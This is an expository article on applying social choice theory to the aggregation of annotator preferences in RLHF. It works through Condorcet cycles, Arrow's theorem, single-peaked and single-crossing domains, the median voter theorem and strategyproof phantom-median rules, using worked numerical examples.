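# Restricted preference domains and the aggregation of human judgements about AI outputs

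## Why aggregating judgements of AI outputs is a voting problem

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. With three or more options, majority voting can produce contradictory results. Two theorems, one by Kenneth Arrow and one by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, show that no other voting rule avoids all such problems if people may rank the options in any order. A restricted preference domain limits which combinations of rankings occur. Suitable restrictions remove much of the difficulty, and economists have studied them since Duncan Black's work in 1948.

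Developers train language models on people's judgements of model outputs. They show annotators several responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of response the annotators prefer. Combining these judgements is a measurement problem if the annotators all want the same thing, but if they want different things, the training procedure also has to give each annotator's view a certain weight, as a voting rule does.

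### Three annotators and a cycle

Suppose three annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. From best to worst, annotator 1 ranks them ABC, annotator 2 BCA and annotator 3 CAB. We then compare each pair of responses by counting how many annotators prefer each one.

| Comparison | Annotators in favour | Annotator against | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 and 3 | 2 | A beats B |
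| B over C | 1 and 2 | 3 | B beats C |
| C over A | 2 and 3 | 1 | C beats A |

A beats B and B beats C, but A loses to C. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and it is now called a Condorcet cycle. Each annotator has a coherent ranking, and the incoherence appears only when the three rankings are combined. A developer who wanted the single best response would get whichever one the order of voting favoured. If A faces B first, A wins but then loses to C. If B faces C first, the final winner is A, and if C faces A first, the final winner is B.

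In the theory's terms, the responses are alternatives, the annotators are voters, and the collection of all the voters' rankings is a profile. The table shows the majority relation, in which x beats y when more voters prefer x to y than y to x. An alternative that beats all the others is a Condorcet winner, and the profile above has none.

There can still be a winner when some responses form a cycle, though. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give a case with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the vote. Someone looking only for the best response could ignore the cycle. They also prove that, if no pair ties, any cycle includes three alternatives that themselves form a cycle, so a search for cycles only needs to check triples.

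When there is a majority cycle among the top responses, sensible voting rules can elect different winners. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters, of whom four rank ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Majority preferences again form a cycle. An alternative's Borda score is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, summed over all voters, and C wins with 25, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then defeats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle and elects B.

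### Two impossibility theorems

Condorcet's example tells against one rule. Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule at all does better, and instead of testing rules one by one he wrote down what a good rule should do. His rules work from rankings alone, with no information about how strongly anyone feels, which is also the position of a developer who asks annotators only which response is better. In the now standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five conditions:

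- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, including profiles in which voters rank some alternatives as equal.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the alternatives from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every profile, whatever the others think.
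- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how the voters rank x against y. If two profiles agree on that pair, the two group rankings must agree on it as well.

Arrow's theorem says that with more than two alternatives no rule satisfies all five.

Pairwise majority voting violates only the social ordering condition. The Borda score always yields a ranking but violates independence. In the example with 23 voters, suppose the four who ranked CAB switch to CBA because they now think less of A. B's score rises from 24 to 28 and passes C's 25, although nobody has changed their mind about B and C.

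The theorem of Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) concerns rules that choose a single winner instead of a whole ranking, and whether voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Mechanism Design*, a set of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, states it for rules that pick one winner from every profile of strict rankings. A rule is strategyproof if no voter, in any profile, can get an outcome they like better by misreporting their ranking. It is surjective if every alternative wins in at least one profile. It is dictatorial if a particular voter's favourite always wins. The theorem is that, with at least three alternatives, every rule that is both surjective and strategyproof is dictatorial.

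The Borda score can give voters a reason to misreport their rankings. Suppose one of the nine voters who rank BCA reports BAC instead. This lowers C's score by one point to 24, level with B. If ties go to the alphabetically earlier response, B now wins, which is the result this voter prefers. A group can remove this incentive by letting one person decide, or by ignoring all but two alternatives and taking a majority vote between them. Neither method suits a group that wants to decide together among all three responses.

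### The assumption behind both theorems

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem both require a voting rule to handle every possible profile. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 216 profiles of strict rankings, or 2,197 if voters may declare ties. Arrow imposed this requirement because someone who designs a rule before learning anything about people's tastes must prepare for all of them. He accepted that the designer sometimes knows more. If the alternatives are ways of sharing a pie among people who care only about their own slice, nobody will rank a smaller slice above a larger one, so the rule doesn't need to handle profiles in which someone does.

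With three annotators and three responses, only 12 of the 216 possible profiles of strict rankings produce a cycle. But Liu and colleagues prove that if three or more annotators each rank the responses at random, with every order equally likely, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. A Condorcet winner also becomes rare, and with three annotators its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. Both results still hold if some responses are more appealing than others, as long as the differences in appeal stay within fixed bounds.

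Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based training cannot accurately capture human preferences. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on assuming that annotators draw their rankings independently and that, as the number of responses grows, many of them are almost equally appealing. Real voters do not fit these assumptions. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, cite several studies, from 1970 onwards, which suggest that cycles are rare in actual elections, so something about people's preferences seems to prevent them.

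A domain restriction is a hypothesis that some preference profiles cannot occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example in which two of three voters always share the same ranking, though not necessarily the same two each time. Majority voting then returns the ranking those two share, and it satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. It produces no cycles, respects unanimity and treats each pair of alternatives separately, and it has no dictator provided that every voter is sometimes the odd one out.

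Writers use the term "domain" in two ways, and the difference matters in practice. In much of the older literature, a domain is a set of permissible rankings, from which each voter may pick freely. Elkind and colleagues define a domain restriction more broadly, as a set of permissible profiles. Suppose three annotators rank responses A, B and C. The condition "nobody ranks B last" restricts single rankings. It excludes ACB and CAB, can be checked one annotator at a time, and leaves 64 of the 216 strict profiles. The condition "there is some response that nobody ranks last" restricts whole profiles. It permits each of the six rankings, and any two of them together, but not ABC, BCA and CAB together, because then every response comes last once. It leaves 168 profiles.

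Either restriction rules out the cycle. For three alternatives, they are two versions of single-peakedness, the condition that each voter has a favourite on a shared line of options and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. To rely on the stricter version, a developer must know beforehand which response is in the middle of the line, perhaps because the responses differ only in length. The looser version requires only that some response can be placed in the middle, which anyone can check once the rankings are collected.

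Some restrictions don't help. Arrow knew that his theorem doesn't require voters to be free to rank all the alternatives in any order, and a typical proof needs this freedom for only three of them. If a restriction leaves even one such triple free, the cycle can still occur among those three alternatives.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way of training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer; if they rank several responses, the developer typically breaks the ranking up into pairs. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to give each response a single number that predicts these marks. The link between numbers and marks is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that an annotator prefers x to y depends only on the difference between their rewards r(x)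 and r(y):

P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward r does not depend on who is judging. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a common truth.

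Such a model cannot fit the preferences of the three annotators with the cycle. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, so A's reward would have to exceed B's by about 0.69. B's reward would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and C's would have to exceed A's, which is impossible because A's would already be higher than C's. The best fit gives all three responses equal rewards and so predicts an even split on every pair, whereas the annotators split two to one.

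Liu and colleagues prove in general that, if no pair of responses ties, a reward that always scores the majority's choice higher exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. The argument about the circle shows that a cycle rules out such a reward. Conversely, a majority relation without ties or cycles is a ranking, and any numbers that decrease down that ranking will work as rewards. A domain restriction that excludes cycles therefore guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that training will find it.

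### How the setting differs from an election

The comparison with voting is loose in several respects. An election has a short list of candidates, and every voter can in principle rank them all. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with RLHF, where the space of alternatives is structured but infinite and annotators see only samples from it. Each annotator judges a small part of the sample, and each response is judged by only a few annotators, who may not represent the population that will use the model.

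It is not obvious what should count as an alternative. Conitzer and colleagues consider the few responses an annotator sees, all possible responses to the prompt, and probability distributions over responses, which reflect the fact that a language model samples its answers at random. Dai and Fleisig prefer to treat each prompt-response pair as an alternative, because the reward function must eventually score any such pair. The responses to a single prompt are the natural alternatives to use when asking about cycles, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt.

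In the basic procedure that Conitzer and colleagues describe, one evaluator ranks the responses to each prompt. A profile with one voter cannot contain a cycle or reveal disagreement. Aggregation still happens, but implicitly, when the reward model fits a single function to judgements that different people made on different prompts. Conitzer and colleagues propose giving each prompt a jury instead, whose members all rank the same responses, and merging the rankings by an explicit voting rule before fitting the reward model. Such juries are nearly indispensable for studying domain restrictions, because a restriction on profiles can be tested only where several people have ranked the same alternatives.

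RLHF also has to score responses that nobody has judged, whereas an election only has to pick a winner. Halpern and colleagues identify three generalisations of this kind: from judged responses to new ones, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the annotators to a wider population. They add that the trained language model's behaviour is what ultimately matters, and that a reward with good aggregation properties need not produce a model that shares them.

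Dai and Fleisig think strategic voting is a less pressing concern here because there are very many alternatives and the outcome is a scoring function instead of a winner. They cite work on a simpler learning problem in which about a tenth of the evaluators had to coordinate before they could change the result substantially. Conitzer and colleagues give a small example that points the other way. Three evaluators privately rate a response 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the average drops to 4, closer to that evaluator's true rating. A juror among three has much more influence on the result than one annotator among thousands has on a shared reward model, so using a jury to bring disagreement into the open would also make manipulation more worthwhile. Taking the median of the ratings removes the incentive, provided that each evaluator wants only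 to bring the result closer to their own rating, which is itself a domain restriction.

This raises two separate questions. Do people's rankings of AI outputs have the kind of structure that prevents cycles, and if so, would current training methods use it? Even if the structure exists, training may not use it, because a reward model does not count majorities. Halpern and colleagues report that, in an idealised setting, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores. The response with the highest Borda score need not be the Condorcet winner, even when one exists.

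## Single-peaked preferences over options on a line

In the 1940s the Scottish economist Duncan Black independently rediscovered majority cycles and began looking for a way to avoid them. According to *Black's Single-Peakedness Condition* (Grofman, 2004), the answer came to him suddenly. He imagined a committee choosing among motions, marked the motions along a horizontal axis, and drew a curve for each member that was higher where the member liked the motion more. If the motions were numerical quantities, such as the legal school-leaving age, he expected each curve to have a single peak, as Vlek (2009) recounts in *Duncan Black*. Someone who wants pupils to leave school at 16 will probably prefer 17 to 18, and 15 to 14. A single peak at 16 doesn't determine whether this person prefers 15 or 18, because those ages lie on opposite sides of it.

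An axis is a left-to-right order of the alternatives. A ranking with favourite t is single-peaked on the axis if, whenever y lies between t and x, the ranking puts y above x. A profile is single-peaked if every voter's ranking is single-peaked on a common axis. The definition depends only on the order of the alternatives, not the distances between them, and reversing the axis does not change which rankings are single-peaked.

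### Checking a ranking

Suppose five annotators rank five responses to one prompt, labelled A to E from shortest to longest.

| Annotator | Ranking, best to worst | Favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | A |
| 2 | BCDEA | B |
| 3 | CBADE | C |
| 4 | DCBAE | D |
| 5 | DECBA | D |

All five rankings are single-peaked on the axis from A to E. Annotator 3, for example, likes C best, prefers B to A among the shorter responses and prefers D to E among the longer ones.

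Elkind and colleagues prove that two other checks are equivalent to this definition. One is to look for valleys. A valley is a set of three alternatives, in axis order, of which the voter ranks the middle one below both of the others. A ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no valley. If y is the middle of a valley, the voter's favourite is not y, so it lies on one side of y. The voter also ranks the valley's alternative on the other side above y. This breaks the definition, which requires y to rank higher than that alternative because y lies between it and the favourite. Conversely, any breach of the definition is a valley with the favourite at one end. Only sets of three consecutive alternatives need checking, because every wider valley contains a narrower one. For five responses, that means checking three triples instead of ten.

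The other check uses the top segments of the ranking, meaning the best alternative, the best two, the best three and so on. Each segment must be an interval of the axis, because a voter with single-peaked preferences starts from the favourite and adds a neighbour at each step. Annotator 3's segments are C, BC, ABC and ABCD.

A sixth annotator might want either a thorough answer or a very brief one and rank the responses EADBC. The ranking is not single-peaked on this axis, because the other three responses lie between the top two, E and A, and there is a valley at C, which the annotator ranks below both B and D. It would be single-peaked on another axis, such as BAEDC. But no axis suits all six annotators, because only the two ends of an axis can come last in a single-peaked ranking, and some of the six put E last, some put A last and one puts C last.

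We can use the same fact about last places to count the rankings that an axis permits. If we fill in a ranking from the bottom, the last place must go to an alternative at one of the two ends of the axis, and the next place up must go to one at either end of what remains. There are two choices at every step until a single alternative is left, so an axis with m alternatives permits 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings.

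| Responses | Possible rankings | Single-peaked on a given axis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 1 in 7.5 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 256 | about 1 in 1,400 |

The restriction is mild for four responses and severe for nine. If five annotators ranked four responses at random, the chance that all five rankings fitted a given axis would be 1 in 243. There are 12 possible axes, not counting reversals, so the chance that any of them fitted would be below 5 per cent. With nine responses and only three annotators, the chance that any axis fitted would be below 1 in 15,000. A large profile is therefore very unlikely to be single-peaked by accident. Fast algorithms can find the axis without trying every possibility.

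### The median voter theorem

The first five annotators' favourites, in order along the line, are A, B, C, D and D. The middle favourite, C, is also the Condorcet winner. It beats A and E by four votes to one, and B and D by three to two.

Black proved that this always happens, a result known as the median voter theorem. Take any single-peaked profile with an odd number n of voters, order the voters by their favourites along the axis, and let c be the favourite of the middle voter. The middle voter prefers c to any alternative x to the left of c. So does every voter whose favourite is further right, because c lies between that favourite and x. These voters, including the middle one, number at least (n+1)/2, which is a majority. The same argument with left and right swapped covers any alternative to the right of c.

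The majority relation also has no cycles below the winner. Suppose three responses formed a cycle in which P beats M, M beats Q and Q beats P, labelled so that M lies between P and Q on the axis. One majority prefers Q to P, and another prefers P to M. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that person ranks Q first, P second and M third. This ranking places M below the responses on both sides of it, which single-peakedness forbids. With an odd number of voters there are no ties either, so the majority relation is a ranking.

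The majority ranking for the five annotators is CBDAE. None of them submitted this ranking, but it is single-peaked on the axis from A to E. Elkind and colleagues show that the majority ranking is always single-peaked when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same axis. Rewards of 5 for C, 4 for B, 3 for D, 2 for A and 1 for E would agree with the majority on every pair. Reward-model training may not produce these rewards, because Borda scores can rank the options differently from the majority even when preferences are single-peaked.

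The argument that rules out cycles involves only three alternatives at a time, so a single axis for the whole set isn't necessary. Kenneth Arrow used this to weaken Black's condition. In his version, voters must have single-peaked preferences over every triple of alternatives, but the axis may change from one triple to the next. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) examines this version in detail.

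Preferences can also fail to be single-peaked without producing a cycle. If the annotator who ranks EADBC replaces annotator 3, the majority ranking becomes DBCEA. But combining EADBC with BCDAE and CDBAE, both of which are single-peaked on the original axis, produces a cycle in which B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. A and E lose to all three, so no response is a Condorcet winner. Gabrielle Demange proved in 1982 that once voters may use all the rankings that an axis permits, allowing even one more ranking makes it possible to construct a profile with no Condorcet winner.

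### Even numbers of voters

With an even number of voters, ties can occur and the guarantees are weaker. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three alternatives on the axis ABC, in which two voters rank BAC and two rank CBA. A ties with C, and C ties with B, yet all four voters prefer B to A. No reward can represent both ties as equal rewards, because A and B would then have equal rewards too. Strict majorities still never form a cycle, so a reward can match the majority preference on every pair that doesn't tie.

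There may also be no single winner. Suppose that six annotators have the favourites A, A, B, D, D and E. The two in the middle favour B and D, so none of B, C and D loses to any other alternative, even though C is nobody's favourite. Black let the committee's chair decide in such cases. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing an odd number of annotators.

### Why lying doesn't help

Under the median rule, each voter names a favourite and the median of these favourites wins. The rule is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. We can confirm this for the five annotators above by trying every possible lie. Annotator 3 already gets C and has no reason to lie. The others have four possible lies each, and none of these gets them an option they prefer to C.

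| Annotator | True favourite | Lies that leave C in place | Lies that change the outcome | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C | D, E | D |
| 2 | B | A, C | D, E | D |
| 4 | D | C, E | A, B | B |
| 5 | D | C, E | A, B | B |

Annotators 1 and 2 would like a shorter response than C, but by misreporting they can only change the outcome to a longer one, and the reverse is true of annotators 4 and 5. Exaggerating doesn't change the median, because it depends on how many favourites lie on each side of it and not on how far away they are. Someone whose favourite is to the left of the median can change the outcome only by reporting a favourite to the right of it, which moves the median away from their own favourite.

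Groups can't gain either. To move the median left, at least one person whose favourite is at the median or to its right must report something further left, and that person ends up worse off.

Existing RLHF methods lack this protection. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two methods designed for annotators with differing preferences can be manipulated, and that in one of them a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. It also proves that without further assumptions any strategyproof method with k annotators may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The paper proposes fitting a separate reward to each annotator and taking the median of the fitted parameters. This method is approximately strategyproof if the range of behaviour that the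 model can learn meets an added condition.

### Moulin's theorem

Other rules besides the median are strategyproof on a line. One is to select the leftmost reported favourite, since the voter who reported it is content and anyone else can only move the outcome further from their own favourite. In 1980 Hervé Moulin found all the strategyproof rules on a line that are anonymous, meaning they treat all voters alike, and Pareto-optimal, meaning they never select an alternative when everyone prefers the same other alternative.

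Fix an axis and a number of voters n. Moulin's theorem is that a rule for profiles that are single-peaked on this axis is anonymous, Pareto-optimal and strategyproof exactly when there are n−1 fixed alternatives, α₁ to αₙ₋₁, such that in every profile

outcome = median(favourite of voter 1, …, favourite of voter n, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁)

The fixed alternatives act as extra votes that never change, and economists call them phantoms. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) describes the procedure, which adds the n−1 phantoms to the n real votes, sorts all 2n−1 along the axis, and takes the median (the nth). If we drop Pareto-optimality and require only that the rule depend solely on the voters' favourites, the same formula holds with n+1 phantoms. This larger class includes rules that ignore the voters altogether, which result from putting every phantom on the same alternative.

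The positions of the phantoms determine the rule. With five annotators there are four phantoms. Placing two at each end gives the plain median of the five favourites, because the phantoms cancel out. Placing all four at the left end selects the leftmost favourite. Placing all four at B makes B the default, which wins unless all five favourites lie on the same side of it.

Phantoms can also be spread out. Suppose that five annotators choose how strict a model should be about risky requests, on a scale from 0 (always help) to 1 (always refuse), and that their favourite values are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1. The median is 0.3 and the average is 0.46. Now add phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In order, the nine votes are

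0, 0.1, **0.2**, 0.3, **0.4**, **0.6**, **0.8**, 0.9, 1

with the phantoms in bold. The fifth vote is 0.4, so that is the outcome. Evenly spaced phantoms like these bring the outcome close to the average, but they don't share the average's weakness. The annotator whose favourite is 0.3 would like a lower outcome. Under averaging, a false report of 0 would bring the result down from 0.46 to 0.4. Under the phantom rule the fifth vote is 0.4 whether this annotator reports 0.3 or 0.

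The phantoms are also the outcomes when the annotators split between 0 and 1. If one annotator reported 1 and the other four reported 0, the outcome would be 0.2. With two annotators at 1 it would be 0.4, with three 0.6 and with four 0.8. A designer who chooses the outcomes in these cases has therefore chosen the phantoms, and by Moulin's theorem the outcome in every other case follows.

The plain median has an advantage even if, as Dai and Fleisig suggest, strategic voting is not a pressing concern in RLHF. Someone who collects only favourites doesn't know the rest of each voter's ranking. In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) therefore ask for a rule whose choice could never lose a majority vote to another alternative, whatever single-peaked rankings lie behind the reported favourites. They also require that changes among the most extreme votes not affect the outcome,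 and that the rule be Pareto-optimal. With an odd number of voters, only the median meets all three requirements. The rule with spread-out phantoms in the example fails the majority requirement, since three of the five annotators prefer 0.3 to the selected value of 0.4.

### Why the axis must come first

Moulin's theorem assumes that everyone knows the axis before the vote and that voters may submit only preferences that fit it. A developer might instead collect rankings first and then look for an axis that fits them. If one exists, there are no majority cycles, and with an odd number of voters the median is the Condorcet winner whichever fitting axis the developer finds. However, the theorem's protection against lying no longer applies.

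Every ranking is single-peaked on some axis, so without an agreed axis there are no grounds for rejecting any ballot, and a voter can create a cycle on purpose. Suppose that three annotators' true rankings are ABC, BCA and CBA. These are single-peaked on the axis ABC, and B is the Condorcet winner. If the third annotator submits CAB instead, the profile becomes Condorcet's cycle. If the rule then selects C, the third annotator has gained their first choice by lying. If it selects A or B, a different annotator can gain in the same way from another profile. For example, suppose that the rule selects A in the cycle and the true rankings are ACB, BCA and CAB. C is the Condorcet winner, but the first annotator can make A win by submitting ABC. So no rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one can prevent every such lie from succeeding.

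In *Manipulation and Single-Peakedness*, Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) consider preferences that are single-peaked on some line and procedures that don't use an order fixed in advance. They prove that only a dictatorial procedure can make truth-telling every voter's best strategy in all cases. They conclude that most real law-making gives voters an incentive to vote insincerely, even on issues with a single dimension.

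With a fixed axis, the risk is instead that some people's preferences don't fit it. The median rule still produces an outcome, since it uses only each voter's favourite option, but it is no longer strategyproof. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, measures how much protection against manipulation remains. A lie is safe if, given the votes the liar knows, it improves the outcome for the liar under some combination of the remaining votes and worsens it under none. When the number of voters n is odd, a voter who knows fewer than (n+1)/2 of the other votes has no safe lie under the median rule.

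With five voters, that means three votes. Suppose the annotator who ranks EADBC knows that two of the others will vote for A and a third for C. E can't win, so an honest vote for E leads to A, B or C, depending on the remaining vote. Voting for A guarantees A, which this annotator prefers to both B and C. If the annotator knew only about the two votes for A, voting for A would be risky, because the other two voters might both choose E, and an honest vote would then elect E.

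Yoshimura also shows that a phantom rule allows safe lies once a voter knows 1 + min(l, r) other votes, where l and r are the numbers of phantoms at the left and right ends. Neither the evenly spaced phantoms in the strictness example nor the four phantoms at B include any at the ends, so knowing a single vote can be enough. Among phantom rules for an odd number of voters, the plain median requires a voter to know the most other votes, so it is the safest choice for a developer who suspects that the announced axis fits most but not all annotators.

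### Trees

Some sets of responses have a natural compromise but no natural order. Suppose a user asks how to learn to cook. Response G is a general introduction, and responses X, Y and Z focus on baking, knife skills and Thai food respectively. X, Y and Z have no obvious order from left to right, but G lies between any two of them.

Demange's 1982 work covers such cases by replacing the line with a tree, a network in which exactly one path connects any two alternatives. A ranking is single-peaked on the tree if every step away from the favourite leads to a lower-ranked alternative. In the cooking example the tree is a star with G at the centre, and a ranking is single-peaked on it exactly when G comes first or second. Someone whose favourite is X must rank G next and may then order Y and Z freely. A star with m alternatives permits 2(m−1)! rankings, which is 12 of the 24 rankings of four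 responses and 80,640 of the 362,880 rankings of nine, compared with 8 and 256 on a line.

With an odd number of voters, there is still a Condorcet winner. We can find it by drawing an arrow along each link of the tree, from the alternative the majority prefers to the one it rejects. A tree contains no loops, so following the arrows backwards must lead to an alternative c that beats all its neighbours. Let d be any alternative further away, and let x be c's neighbour on the path to d. A majority prefers c to x. Each member of that majority must also prefer x to d, since otherwise they would rank x below alternatives on both sides of it, which single-peakedness rules out. So they all prefer c to d.

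The majority ranking below the winner can still contain a cycle. If three annotators rank four responses GXYZ, GYZX and GZXY, G wins unanimously, but X, Y and Z form a cycle below it. Demange proved that a line is the only kind of tree that rules this out. The cycle matters for a reward model, which has to score all four responses. There is also no Condorcet winner if the language model generates only X, Y and Z.

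There are also strategyproof rules for trees. Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, study a simple kind. Each rule has a fixed endpoint of the tree. It takes the smallest connected part of the tree containing all the reported favourites and selects the alternative in that part nearest to the endpoint. On a line, this is the leftmost or the rightmost favourite. They prove that, if every alternative is the favourite in at least one permitted ranking, all these rules are strategyproof exactly when every permitted ranking is single-peaked on the tree. The sixth annotator from earlier, who ranks EADBC, shows how a ranking that isn't single-peaked can reward a dishonest vote. If everyone else votes for C under the leftmost rule, an honest vote for E leaves C as the winner, but a vote for A makes A win, which this annotator prefers to C.

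### Circles

Weekdays and times of day form a circle, and people choosing a meeting time may have preferences that decline in both directions from a favourite time. In 2020 Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner introduced a version of single-peakedness for such cases. A ranking is single-peaked on a circle if we can cut the circle somewhere to get a line on which the ranking is single-peaked, and different voters may need different cuts.

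Majority cycles can therefore occur again. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are all single-peaked on a circle of three alternatives, with a different cut for each. Preferences on a circle can produce any pattern of majority wins and losses. The conclusion of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also holds again, so every strategyproof rule under which each alternative can win is dictatorial.

A circle can also arise from an ordinary quantity when some people dislike a middle value most and prefer values further from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-caved, and residents might have them when deciding where along a road to put a polluting factory. If everyone's preferences are single-caved on the same axis, there are still no majority cycles when the number of voters is odd, because single-caved rankings are single-peaked rankings reversed, and reversing every ranking only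 reverses the majority relation. Strategyproof rules are much less useful, though, because they can choose only between the two ends of the axis.

When some voters have single-peaked preferences and others have single-caved ones, joining the ends of the axis makes a circle that fits everyone's preferences. The annotator who ranks EADBC fits on this circle, with E and A side by side, which is why this person could form a cycle with two annotators whose preferences were single-peaked. Even if everyone judges outputs by length, cycles can still occur when some people prefer a moderate length and others prefer very short or very long outputs.

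### When an axis is plausible

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human preferences, teaches single-peakedness and Moulin's theorem as a way to avoid the impossibility theorems when annotators disagree. The approach is most promising when the alternatives are settings of a single quantity. A developer might ask people how long answers to a certain kind of question should be, or how readily a model should refuse. The developer knows the order of the settings before anyone votes, and most people will probably prefer a setting close to their ideal to one further away. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) suggests model size as an axis for comparing AI systems, because small models are more efficient while accuracy may be highest at a medium or large size.

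Actual responses are harder to place on a line because they differ in more than the measured quantity. Suppose the 200-word response in a set contains a mistake. Annotators who care about accuracy will rank it below both the shorter and the longer responses, so their rankings won't be single-peaked by length. If every annotator ranks it last, moving it to one end of the line can make the rankings single-peaked again. If only the annotators who notice the mistake mark it down, there may be no order that makes everyone's rankings single-peaked.

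An axis that is easy to measure may also have little to do with how people judge. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports rankings by language-model judges of responses from five models to 3,000 questions. Among 149,290 pairs, the judges preferred the longer response 53.7 per cent of the time, and the correlation between length and rank was close to zero. The judges therefore had no strong common taste for longer responses. Their preferences could still have been single-peaked in length, because judges who each favoured a different length, or who all favoured a medium one, could produce the same averages. Testing this would require checking whether any judge, in ranking a set of responses, placed one below both a shorter and a longer response.

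Preferences about how strict a model should be may not be single-peaked. For example, a model might respond to a medical question with a full answer, a vague answer with many warnings, or a refusal. These replies run from permissive to strict, but some people may rank the vague answer last because they feel a model should either answer properly or say plainly that it won't. If others rank the full answer last because they consider it dangerous, and still others rank the refusal last because they find it unacceptable, then no ordering of the three replies makes everyone's preferences single-peaked, since somebody will always rank the middle reply last.

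Responses that differ in kind may have no natural order. Three poems on different subjects, or three plans for a weekend, don't lie on any obvious line, and neither do responses that vary independently in length, tone and accuracy. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's result does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one dimension.

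## Single-crossing preferences of voters on a line

When responses differ in several ways, we may not be able to place them sensibly on a line, but we may still be able to place the annotators on one. A profile is single-crossing if we can order the voters so that, for every pair of alternatives, opinion switches at most once along the order. Either everyone agrees about the pair, or everyone up to some point prefers one alternative and everyone after that point prefers the other. The switching point can differ from pair to pair, but the order of the voters must be the same for every pair.

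The idea comes from the economics of taxation. In the 1970s James Mirrlees and Kevin Roberts observed that people voting on income tax may form such an order. If a fairly rich person prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, then a poorer person, who gains more from redistribution, should too. *Politics and Income Taxes* (Berliant and Boyer, 2022) describes the simplest models, in which everyone pays the same rate on their earnings and receives the same payment from the proceeds. Preferences over the rate need not be single-peaked. Someone may like a middling rate less than either a low or a high one, because a low rate lets them keep more of what they earn and a high rate lets them work less and rely on the payment. But preferences are still single-crossing, and the median individual's choice wins a majority vote. Economists had stated various conditions of this sort before *Majority voting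 with single-crossing preferences* (Gans and Smart, 1996) showed that they all imply, or are equivalent to, a general version of single-crossing.

### Two scores and a weight

Suppose three responses have scores for helpfulness and safety, and annotators accept these scores but disagree about how much safety matters. If a response has helpfulness h and safety s, an annotator who puts weight w on safety gives it a total score of (1−w)h + ws.

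| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 8.3 |

Three annotators with these weights rank the responses ABC, BCA and CBA. The second and third prefer both B and C to A, while the first and second prefer B to C. The majority ranking is therefore BCA, the ranking of the annotator with the middle weight.

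Annotators who differ only in how they weigh two scores are always single-crossing, however many responses there are. The difference between the totals of responses x and y is

(1−w)(hₓ − hᵧ) + w(sₓ − sᵧ)

This difference is linear in w, so it crosses zero at most once unless it is zero throughout. If we order the annotators by weight, their preference between x and y therefore switches at most once. In the example, A and B tie at a weight of 1/3, A and C at 8/17 (about 0.47), and B and C at 5/8. An annotator with one of these weights would be indifferent between the two tied responses, but we can ignore this case when rankings are strict.

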